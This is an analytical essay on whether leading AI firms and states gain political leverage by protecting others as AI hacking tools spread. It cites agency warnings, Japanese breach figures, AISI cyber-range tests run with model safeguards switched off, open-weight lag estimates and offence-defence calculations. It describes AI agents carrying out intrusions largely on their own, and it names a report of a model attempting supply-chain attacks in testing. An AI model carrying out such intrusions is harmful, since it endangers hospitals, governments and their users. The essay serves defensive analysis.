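# Leading AI firms and states as providers of security when dangerous capabilities spread

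## What does it mean to depend on AI leaders for security?

AI systems can now find weaknesses in computer networks and break in with little human help, and cheap versions are widely used. Organisations that cannot keep up may turn for protection to the few firms and governments with the best AI. Those suppliers would then control something that hospitals, banks and whole countries need, which might give them political power. Whether this happens depends on practical matters such as how many suppliers there are and who can switch a service off.

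A hospital may keep its website, booking system and patient records on networks that outsiders can reach, and face automated intrusion attempts at all hours. It needs someone to find and repair flaws in its software before an intruder uses them, and to notice intrusions while they are happening. It also needs to know which messages are real, such as whether a caller asking for a patient's file is the consultant they sound like. A small IT department can do some of this, but can hardly do all of it overnight.

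Outside help could come from AI laboratories, from cloud and security companies, or from the state. Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the models, sell access to them and watch their own services for misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Some developers also run restricted-access programmes, which give selected defenders a strong model before the public gets it. Cloud and security companies such as Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks host an organisation's data or guard its network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, plans a national network of defensive AI agents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) puts the budget for the network's first phase at £60 million. These groups overlap, since Google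 trains frontier models, rents out cloud computing and owns the security company Wiz.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the makers did not intend. An exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, and a patch is the change that removes it. A patch protects the hospital only once the hospital has installed it. This takes time because a faulty update can itself bring a system down. AI has made the problem harder by increasing the number of patches. In October 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. The Record reported that the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

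Compute is the computing power used to train an AI model (training compute) or run it (inference compute). A frontier AI holder is a firm or state that controls the most capable models and has the compute to run them at scale. The compute matters because one copy of an excellent model is not enough to check the software of a whole health service. A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Customers use it over the internet, and the developer can deny them access. An open-weight model has parameters (the numbers that training produces) that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back or see what people do with it.

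### The argument in four links

The case for expecting AI leaders to gain power as protectors runs as follows:

1. Attack capability spreads from a few holders to many actors.
2. The leaders keep an advantage in defence, so that their models, compute or view of the world's networks protect people better than anything available elsewhere.
3. Others come to depend on them. Dependence here means that losing the supplier would be costly because no good substitute is available in time.
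4. Dependence yields leverage, which is the ability to obtain concessions by offering, conditioning or withholding the service.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Even if attack tools spread widely, a free open-weight model may protect the hospital about as well as the best closed one, depending on how quickly capabilities spread from the frontier. The leaders may sell the best product, but if the hospital can choose among several adequate vendors, losing one would disrupt it for only a few weeks. Or the hospital may depend wholly on a single supplier that cannot exploit this dependence, because the law forbids cutting off a hospital or because the supplier needs the contract just as badly. Theories of protection, which mostly concern states and their weaker allies, deal at length with this last case.

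A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The numbers are only an illustration, but they are a reason to test the links one at a time, beginning with the spread of attack capability.

### Is attack capability spreading?

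In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would open up intrusion to a wider range of states and other actors. For most of 2026, the number of attacks did not reflect this. Early in the year the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held roughly steady since the previous autumn, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). As late as 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

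Two months later the agency's account had changed. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, three of its officials reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attacks hit several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model work through the stages of an intrusion largely by itself. The frameworks were built for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to test them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the officials, attackers run these frameworks on cheap and capable open models and on closed models they access through illegal resellers. A developer that keeps its model closed therefore does not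 fully control who uses it.

The same officials stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools let a typical attacker do nothing they couldn't do before, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also easy for defenders to spot, although the officials warned that future tools might be stealthier.

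American agencies describe much the same thing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that by November it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It too found that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods or the flaws they target. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting organisations worldwide since at least October, across several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. As Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, "super intelligence" is the term that a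 Trump administration order prescribes for artificial intelligence, so the FBI's title does not mean that attackers have machines cleverer than people. Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts, according to Otto (2026) in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.

Individual cases show more clearly how little skill an attacker now needs. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports, citing analyst Eric Loui, that the security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many of these groups manage with older open models such as China's DeepSeek. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found a way in after 90 minutes.

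Withdrawing a tool does not seem to help much once it is out. Artex, the framework that drew the most official attention in the autumn, was released as open-source software in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), summarising a report in The Hacker News, reports 8,427 Artex installations visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures how widely the tool has spread rather than the number of attackers.

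On this evidence, the first link holds for one kind of capability. Many people can now cheaply exploit weaknesses that defenders knew about or should have known about. The most advanced models can do more. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. After that, on 1 December, the agency published the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The attacks that officials described in the autumn did not require that level of capability.

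### Japan's figures

Japan has published the most useful data. Companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, and in October the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, released preliminary counts for the first time. The table is based on its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026), with a daily average added.

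| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate nearly doubled between April and September and then rose fivefold. Kyushu University and its hospital were among the organizations that reported possible leaks in late October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

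The jump is too large to dismiss, but one attack can produce several reports. When a company has hired a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same incident. A break-in at one cloud provider can affect many of its customers at once, a pattern that *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) describes as increasingly common. A handful of such break-ins could account for many of October's reports. However, the count leaves out government bodies and finance and telecommunications firms, which report through other channels. The widely repeated total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

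The regulator's table also doesn't record which breaches involved AI. Nippon.com Staff write that many of them "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. That is plausible given what the British and American agencies were seeing in the same weeks, but it is still an inference from timing.

### How much of the rise is due to AI, and is it disorder?

The British and Japanese evidence is hard to combine because the NCSC reports a rise in attacks that use AI, while Japan reports a rise in breaches of every kind. Some of the attackers who used AI would presumably have struck anyway by older means. Nobody has published both kinds of data for the same set of incidents, with an estimate of what the attackers would have done without AI, which we would need to tell how much AI has added. In the United States, a CISA spokesperson would not even say how many federal agencies AI attacks had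 affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), and the FBI's warning gives no number of incidents.

The record is also very short. When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise starting in September. The difference may partly be because the review, which includes the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) as a chapter, covers the year to 31 August. Delays in discovering and reporting intrusions may also contribute. The rise covers about three months, too short a period to tell whether it is a lasting change or a burst following the release of new tools.

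Reuters conducted the broadest survey so far, asking 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about October (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Most reported sharp increases, many between 30% and 100%. Cisco's caseload was more than double its average for the year. Sophos and Huntress, however, saw no change from October 2025, and Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones. Most of these companies sell help against attacks and have an interest in alarm, which makes the flat figures from three of them stronger evidence.

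Some versions of the argument depend on disorder as well as a rise in attacks. Ordinary precautions would have to stop working, and organisations would have to be unable to get help on ordinary terms, so that a powerful protector became hard to refuse. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that the British prime minister said AI was used in a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits, and that Canada's government reported AI attacks on its own systems. But US officials put most of that month's widespread outages down to technical faults, Skinner reports, and CyberScoop adds that the rush to install patches for flaws found by AI appears to have caused part of the trouble. And if ordinary good practice would still have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw, then the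 precautions work where people take them. So far, defenders seem to be under heavy strain, but the situation doesn't seem to amount to disorder.

Help did run short in one place. Guy Segal, who heads the Israeli incident-response company Sygnia, told Reuters that on 29 October the company turned away as many victims as in the whole first half of the year. A hospital that called Sygnia that day would have depended on a supplier with no substitute at hand. But Sygnia provides specialists who clean up after break-ins, and it is not a frontier AI holder. Against this autumn's attacks, the hospital most needed people to install patches and close forgotten accounts, and it could have hired them without an AI laboratory's help.

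## How long does the leaders' technical advantage last?

The argument's second step is that the leaders keep an advantage in defence. Better models are the most obvious source of that advantage, but other developers catch up. The preparation window is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, when defenders can repair what attackers will soon be able to break. For cyber skills, the window has recently lasted about four to seven months, measured from the release of a leading closed model to the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. A hospital that waits half a year can therefore download a model roughly as good as the best ones on sale when it started waiting, although the leading laboratories will have better models by then.

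### How a capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same technical progress can spread a capability and keep the leaders in front. Their framework starts with *i*, the money an actor invests in training compute. Hardware turns the money into a budget of *b* computing operations, so b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for how much computing a dollar buys. Training turns those operations into a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. Together these give:

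p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a technical score, such as a language model's error when it predicts unseen text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a program. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes a threshold.

The computing power that machine-learning chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years, and from 2012 to 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the cost of a given level of performance falls each year, more actors can afford it (the access effect). Any given budget, including the leader's, also buys more performance each year (the performance effect).

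Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors: a large investor at the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate training budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The large investor can do so after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three. By then the large investor has a much better model, perhaps with a new capability that nobody else has.

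The framework gives no dates, but the lag can be estimated by assuming that efficiency gains multiply the value of a training dollar by a constant factor *g* each year. A rival that spends 1/k as much as the leader then reaches the leader's present performance after ln(k)/ln(g) years. The rates above for chips and image recognition imply a *g* of about 3.6, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 22 months behind.

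### What the lead is worth, and what shortens it

Pilz and colleagues argue that large investors could use their lead for defence. A laboratory with the best model could find flaws in common software before weaker models can exploit them, or offer tools that detect attacks by those models. Whether this makes customers safer depends partly on how big the lead is and whether the field favours the attacker, as Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology might.

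The leaders' technical advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, a level beyond which a better model brings little or no extra benefit. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leading lab can hardly do this job better than a student. At a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping the leader, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. Cyber defence could have such ceilings. If one model had already found every exploitable flaw in a program, a better model would find nothing more.

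Publishing a model's weights shortens the lead much more abruptly. The three-actor example assumes that everyone can use only the models they train themselves. Once a secondary actor publishes the weights of a model with Capability X, the individual gets that capability the same day and can keep it for good. Theft gives the thief the same access, and comparisons of published models would not reveal it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

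Other factors favour the leaders. The leaders have raised their spending faster than anyone else. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. They also publish less about their methods than they used to. Even a small lead can bring a large advantage in high-speed trading, and the same might be true when an attacker's model competes directly with a defender's.

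Pilz and colleagues proposed this conceptual model in 2023 and made no claim about how steep the curves really are. Measurements from 2026 allow a rough test.

### The gap between open and closed models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of that question. The paper covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

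AISI first gave them 70 short, self-contained tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the leading closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

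The other test used a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole intrusion by itself. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was already behind the frontier when it was released.

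AISI used these results to estimate the gap at four to seven months. It had previously estimated six to ten months, based on its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared prices on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. Pilz and colleagues wrote about the falling cost of training a model, and the cost of using one seems to fall in much the same way, at least for skills that are no longer new.

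AISI notes several limits to its estimate. It did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably slightly understates what they can do. It has only a few ranges, and when a model stalls on one, the cause may be a lack of hacking skill or an inability to stick to a long plan. Nobody defended the simulated networks. AISI also cannot tell from the lag whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

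A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means the leaders' models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the followers' models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. If the frontier keeps speeding up, the gap in capability could grow even as the lag shrinks.

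Open-weight models have caught up quickly enough to suggest that a large advantage in compute gives a shorter lead in model quality than one might expect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where the leading open models in these tests come from. For that ratio of about seven to one, the formula above gives a lag of about a year and a half. The comparison is crude, since a country's total is not a laboratory's training budget and algorithms for language models may be improving faster than those for image recognition did. The framework also leaves out that developers can learn from each other's products, for example by training a model on a stronger model's answers.

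### Why different tests give different gaps

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI was about to make open-weight. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it "significantly below" the leading closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a test with 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which would let an attacker take over the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. The agencies called their findings preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone.

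Yet Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. No model, open or closed, had done that before April. Open models were only about three months behind in achieving a first complete run, but they were much further behind in reliability, since the two best closed models finished six and seven runs out of ten.

Long tasks widen such differences because each step is another chance to fail. Without retries, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes all 32 steps of a task in about 72% of attempts, compared with 19% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Real runs allow retries, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but they show how two models with similar scores on short tasks can perform very differently on a network.

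Tests also can't measure improvement beyond their maximum score. By May, the newest closed models could solve nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short tasks, so the set could no longer measure their full ability. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the measured gap on that test can now only stay the same or narrow, however much the leaders improve.

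"Cyber" covers several skills, so a model can match the leaders on one benchmark and still trail them on another. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports results for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities.

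Official assessments can therefore sound more contradictory than they are. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, while AISI put the same model four to seven months behind. Both can be true, because a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability when the frontier moves as fast as it did in the spring of 2026.

### Newer measurements

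Several later comparisons found a lag in the same range. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic in September that GLM-5.3 had made skills like those of Mythos Preview widely available, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, and has reason to stress the danger of its releases, but others report similar figures. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines several cyber tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a Lyptus Research study with 291 tasks.

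The newest measure, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), compares Moonshot's latest model with one that represented the closed frontier in June. The two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while openly available models have become more skilled.

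| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Internal cyber tests | Models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 |
| The Decoder | 291 tasks (Lyptus Research) | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | Combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
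| AISI | Three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 |

The last figure runs to October, when Moonshot released the model. The weights followed in November, so the gap was five months for anyone who needed to run the model privately. All the figures start from the closed model's release or announcement, but the developer has the model before then, so its head start is longer than the table shows.

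Cyber skills seem to spread a little more slowly than general AI abilities. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its index of overall capability. The individual in the Capability X example may have to wait even longer, because the best open models need more hardware than most people own. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year, though it also measured general ability rather than cyber skills.

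Meanwhile, the leading models have improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the result that prompted the NCSC's post of the same day. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports median times and costs per run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

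In the NCSC post, Peter Haigh warns that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (quoted by KBY Technologies) and tells IT teams to expose less of their networks to the internet.

The result should be discounted somewhat before it is applied to a hospital. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would be on for ordinary customers. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alerts. Zorz reports that some standard Windows protections were off, the software lacked patches from September onwards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, the network had none of the neglected old systems that make many real networks easier to enter.

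Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leaders, one that can solve Zero Energy should appear between about April and July 2027, counting from AISI's announcement. This extrapolates from a short record, but a hospital planning its security budget would be unwise to assume it has much longer.

### A better model, earlier knowledge and more copies

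A firm or state with frontier AI may be ahead because it has a better model, learned of particular flaws earlier, or can run more copies of a model at once. Weaker models catching up affects each of these advantages differently.

A better model loses its advantage in any given skill once open models have that skill, and the leader has to renew the advantage with its next model. That works as long as there is room to improve, and there still seems to be plenty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. For simpler work, there may already be little room left to improve. The attacks that officials described in the autumn used familiar weaknesses, and a hospital gains little from using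 the world's best model to find a flaw that a cheap one would also find.

Knowing about vulnerabilities earlier is a different kind of advantage, because its benefits can last after others catch up. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Where owners have installed the patches, those flaws stay closed however good later open models become. But knowledge of an unpatched flaw loses its value once other models can find it.

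The advantage can lose its value even sooner, because a published patch shows others where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes some time before users receive them as an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Even if the leaders are several months ahead, users can therefore have only days or hours to install an update before attackers can exploit the flaw. A hospital that is slow to patch loses much of the benefit of the leaders' head start.

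The leaders' ability to run more copies of their models is the advantage that lasts longest. If everyone had equally good models, the actor with the most compute could still examine more software, more often, and watch more networks at once. Pilz and colleagues argue that even when performance ceilings leave the leaders' models hardly better than others, the leaders can run more of them for defence. The concentration of compute in the United States suggests that this advantage is large. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. The open-weight comparisons give no evidence that the advantage is shrinking.

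The value of running extra copies of a model depends on the task. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, one run against each of a thousand networks the size of Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, which a health service could pay without owning a data centre. Real hospital networks are larger and messier, but checking them periodically would not require exceptional amounts of compute, though continuously monitoring a whole country's systems might. The advantage also may not be limited to the laboratories. Once an open-weight model is good enough for the task, any company with large data centres can run thousands of copies of it, even if the company has never trained a frontier model.

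## Does a stronger model make its users safer?

The leading firms' models are several months ahead, but they make a hospital safer only if someone uses them to close the ways into its network. A stronger model can find more flaws in the hospital's software and can often write the patches. The hospital still has to install them, and attackers are searching the same software with their own models. A simple calculation suggests that a stronger model greatly helps an organisation that installs nearly every patch in time, but does very little for one that installs half of them.

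### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how much defenders must spend to offset a given amount of spending by attackers. Writers also use the phrase for the damage that attacks do, or for how easily one side can coerce the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews several such meanings and argues that an overall verdict on whether AI favours attackers or defenders is probably not much use, because the aim either way is to move the balance towards defence.

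The usual definition of the offense-defense balance treats it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and beating a defender who has spent $2 million should take $6 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as the sums grow. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so the money spent finishing the wall buys far more protection than the money spent starting it. Germany's 1940 invasion plan relied on France not having extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium.

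Their cyber model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers and users do not know about. A program has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If both search at random, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

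E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Attacker's expected zero-days at equal effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
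| 99 | 1 | 100 |

When an attacker and a defender have each searched only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once each has found more than half of the flaws, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive" scaling, or OD-scaling.

They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions and give four conditions that together produce it. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. Any smaller investment must leave gaps that the attacker can use. Finally, the attack must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and otherwise fail.

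The cyber model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add during the search. AI that helps programmers write more code may also lead them to add flaws faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They expect it to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

The "defender" in the model represents everyone with an interest in fixing the software, and a flaw stops being a zero-day as soon as any of them finds it. But the flaw is still as dangerous as before to a hospital that has not installed the patch.

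### A worked example

Garfinkel and Dafoe count the attacker's zero-days, but a hospital cares about whether the attacker has even one way in. Suppose that its software has N flaws, that an attacker finds each with probability *a*, and that the defender finds and fixes each with probability *d*. The attacker can use a given flaw with probability a(1 − d). If the two searches are independent, the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is:

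1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. If the defender fixes none of them, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding a way in. Fixing half the flaws lowers that chance only to about 92%, while fixing 90% lowers it to about 40% and fixing 99% lowers it to 5%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the second half of the work, which favours companies selling models that find flaws others miss.

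Fixing the same share of flaws protects a larger system less well. With 1,000 flaws, a defender who fixes 99% still faces a 39% chance that an attacker finds one of the rest. Attackers also improve, and if they find 20% of the flaws instead of 5%, the chance in the smaller system rises from 5% to 18%.

However, *d* is the probability that the defender both finds a flaw and fixes it in time. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws but installs only half the patches before an attack, *d* is about 0.5 and the chance that the attacker has a way in is back to 92%. The next table separates finding from fixing and shows this chance for a weaker model that finds 90% of the flaws and a stronger one that finds 99%.

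| Share of patches installed in time | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 92% |
| 90% | 62% | 42% |
| 99% | 42% | 9% |
| 100% | 39% | 5% |

The better model lowers the chance by two percentage points for the organisation that installs half its patches in time, and by about 33 points for the one that installs 99%. A hospital in the first row would gain far more by keeping the weaker model and patching faster.

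The percentages are not estimates of actual risk, because real flaws differ in how easy they are to find and how much damage they allow, and a hospital has other defences behind its software. But finding and fixing should still multiply each other in real networks, so a weakness in one limits what the other can achieve.

### When both sides find the same flaws

The example so far assumes that the flaws the defender finds are independent of those the attacker finds. Dropping that assumption means replacing *d* in the formula with *c*, the probability that the defender has already fixed a flaw, given that the attacker has found it. Fixing the same flaws that the attacker finds can protect a defender as well as fixing nearly all flaws. A defender who fixes only half of all flaws, but 99% of those that the attacker finds, faces a 5% chance instead of 92%.

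Before AI tools, attackers and defenders may have found few of the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so defenders' searches hardly hindered them. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that the most sophisticated study available in 2019 supported this claim but did not settle it. They add that highly optimised tools might have more findings in common than people do, which would favour defence. Two users of the same AI model should have even more findings in common, though how many more is unclear.

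In one suggestive case, a defender with an AI model found the same flaw as attackers. Of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft disclosed on 10 November, attackers were known to be exploiting one, in the email program Outlook. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, Microsoft credits its discovery to Benoît Sevens, who used Anthropic's Claude. However, the attackers apparently found the flaw first, and their attacks may have led Sevens to it.

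The best argument that a frontier model protects its users is probably that it finds nearly all the software flaws that weaker models find. If so, a defender with a few months' lead can fix most of the flaws that attackers with open-weight models are about to discover. But by the same reasoning, a defender only needs a model about as good as the attackers' to fix the flaws they will find, and that may be well short of the best in the world. A hospital that faces criminals with cheap open models could get much of the benefit by having a similar model search its software first.

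Overlap can also hurt, because a published patch shows attackers where to look. Suppose that defenders find 99 of the 100 flaws and publish all the fixes, but the hospital installs only half of them in time. If publication raises the attacker's chance of finding each published flaw that remains unpatched from 5% to 20%, the attacker can expect about ten usable flaws, compared with five if nobody had searched. The 20% is an assumption, but a reasonable one given how cheaply GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks. The hospital is worse off only until it installs the remaining patches, whereas flaws that nobody looks for can stay dangerous for years.

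### Is security a contest of spending?

In April 2026, days after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, Drew Breunig (2026) concluded in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that defenders must spend more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on using them. Breunig, a writer, based this on AISI's first test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, which Breunig priced at $12,500. Three of ten attempts succeeded, and AISI saw no sign that larger budgets stopped helping.

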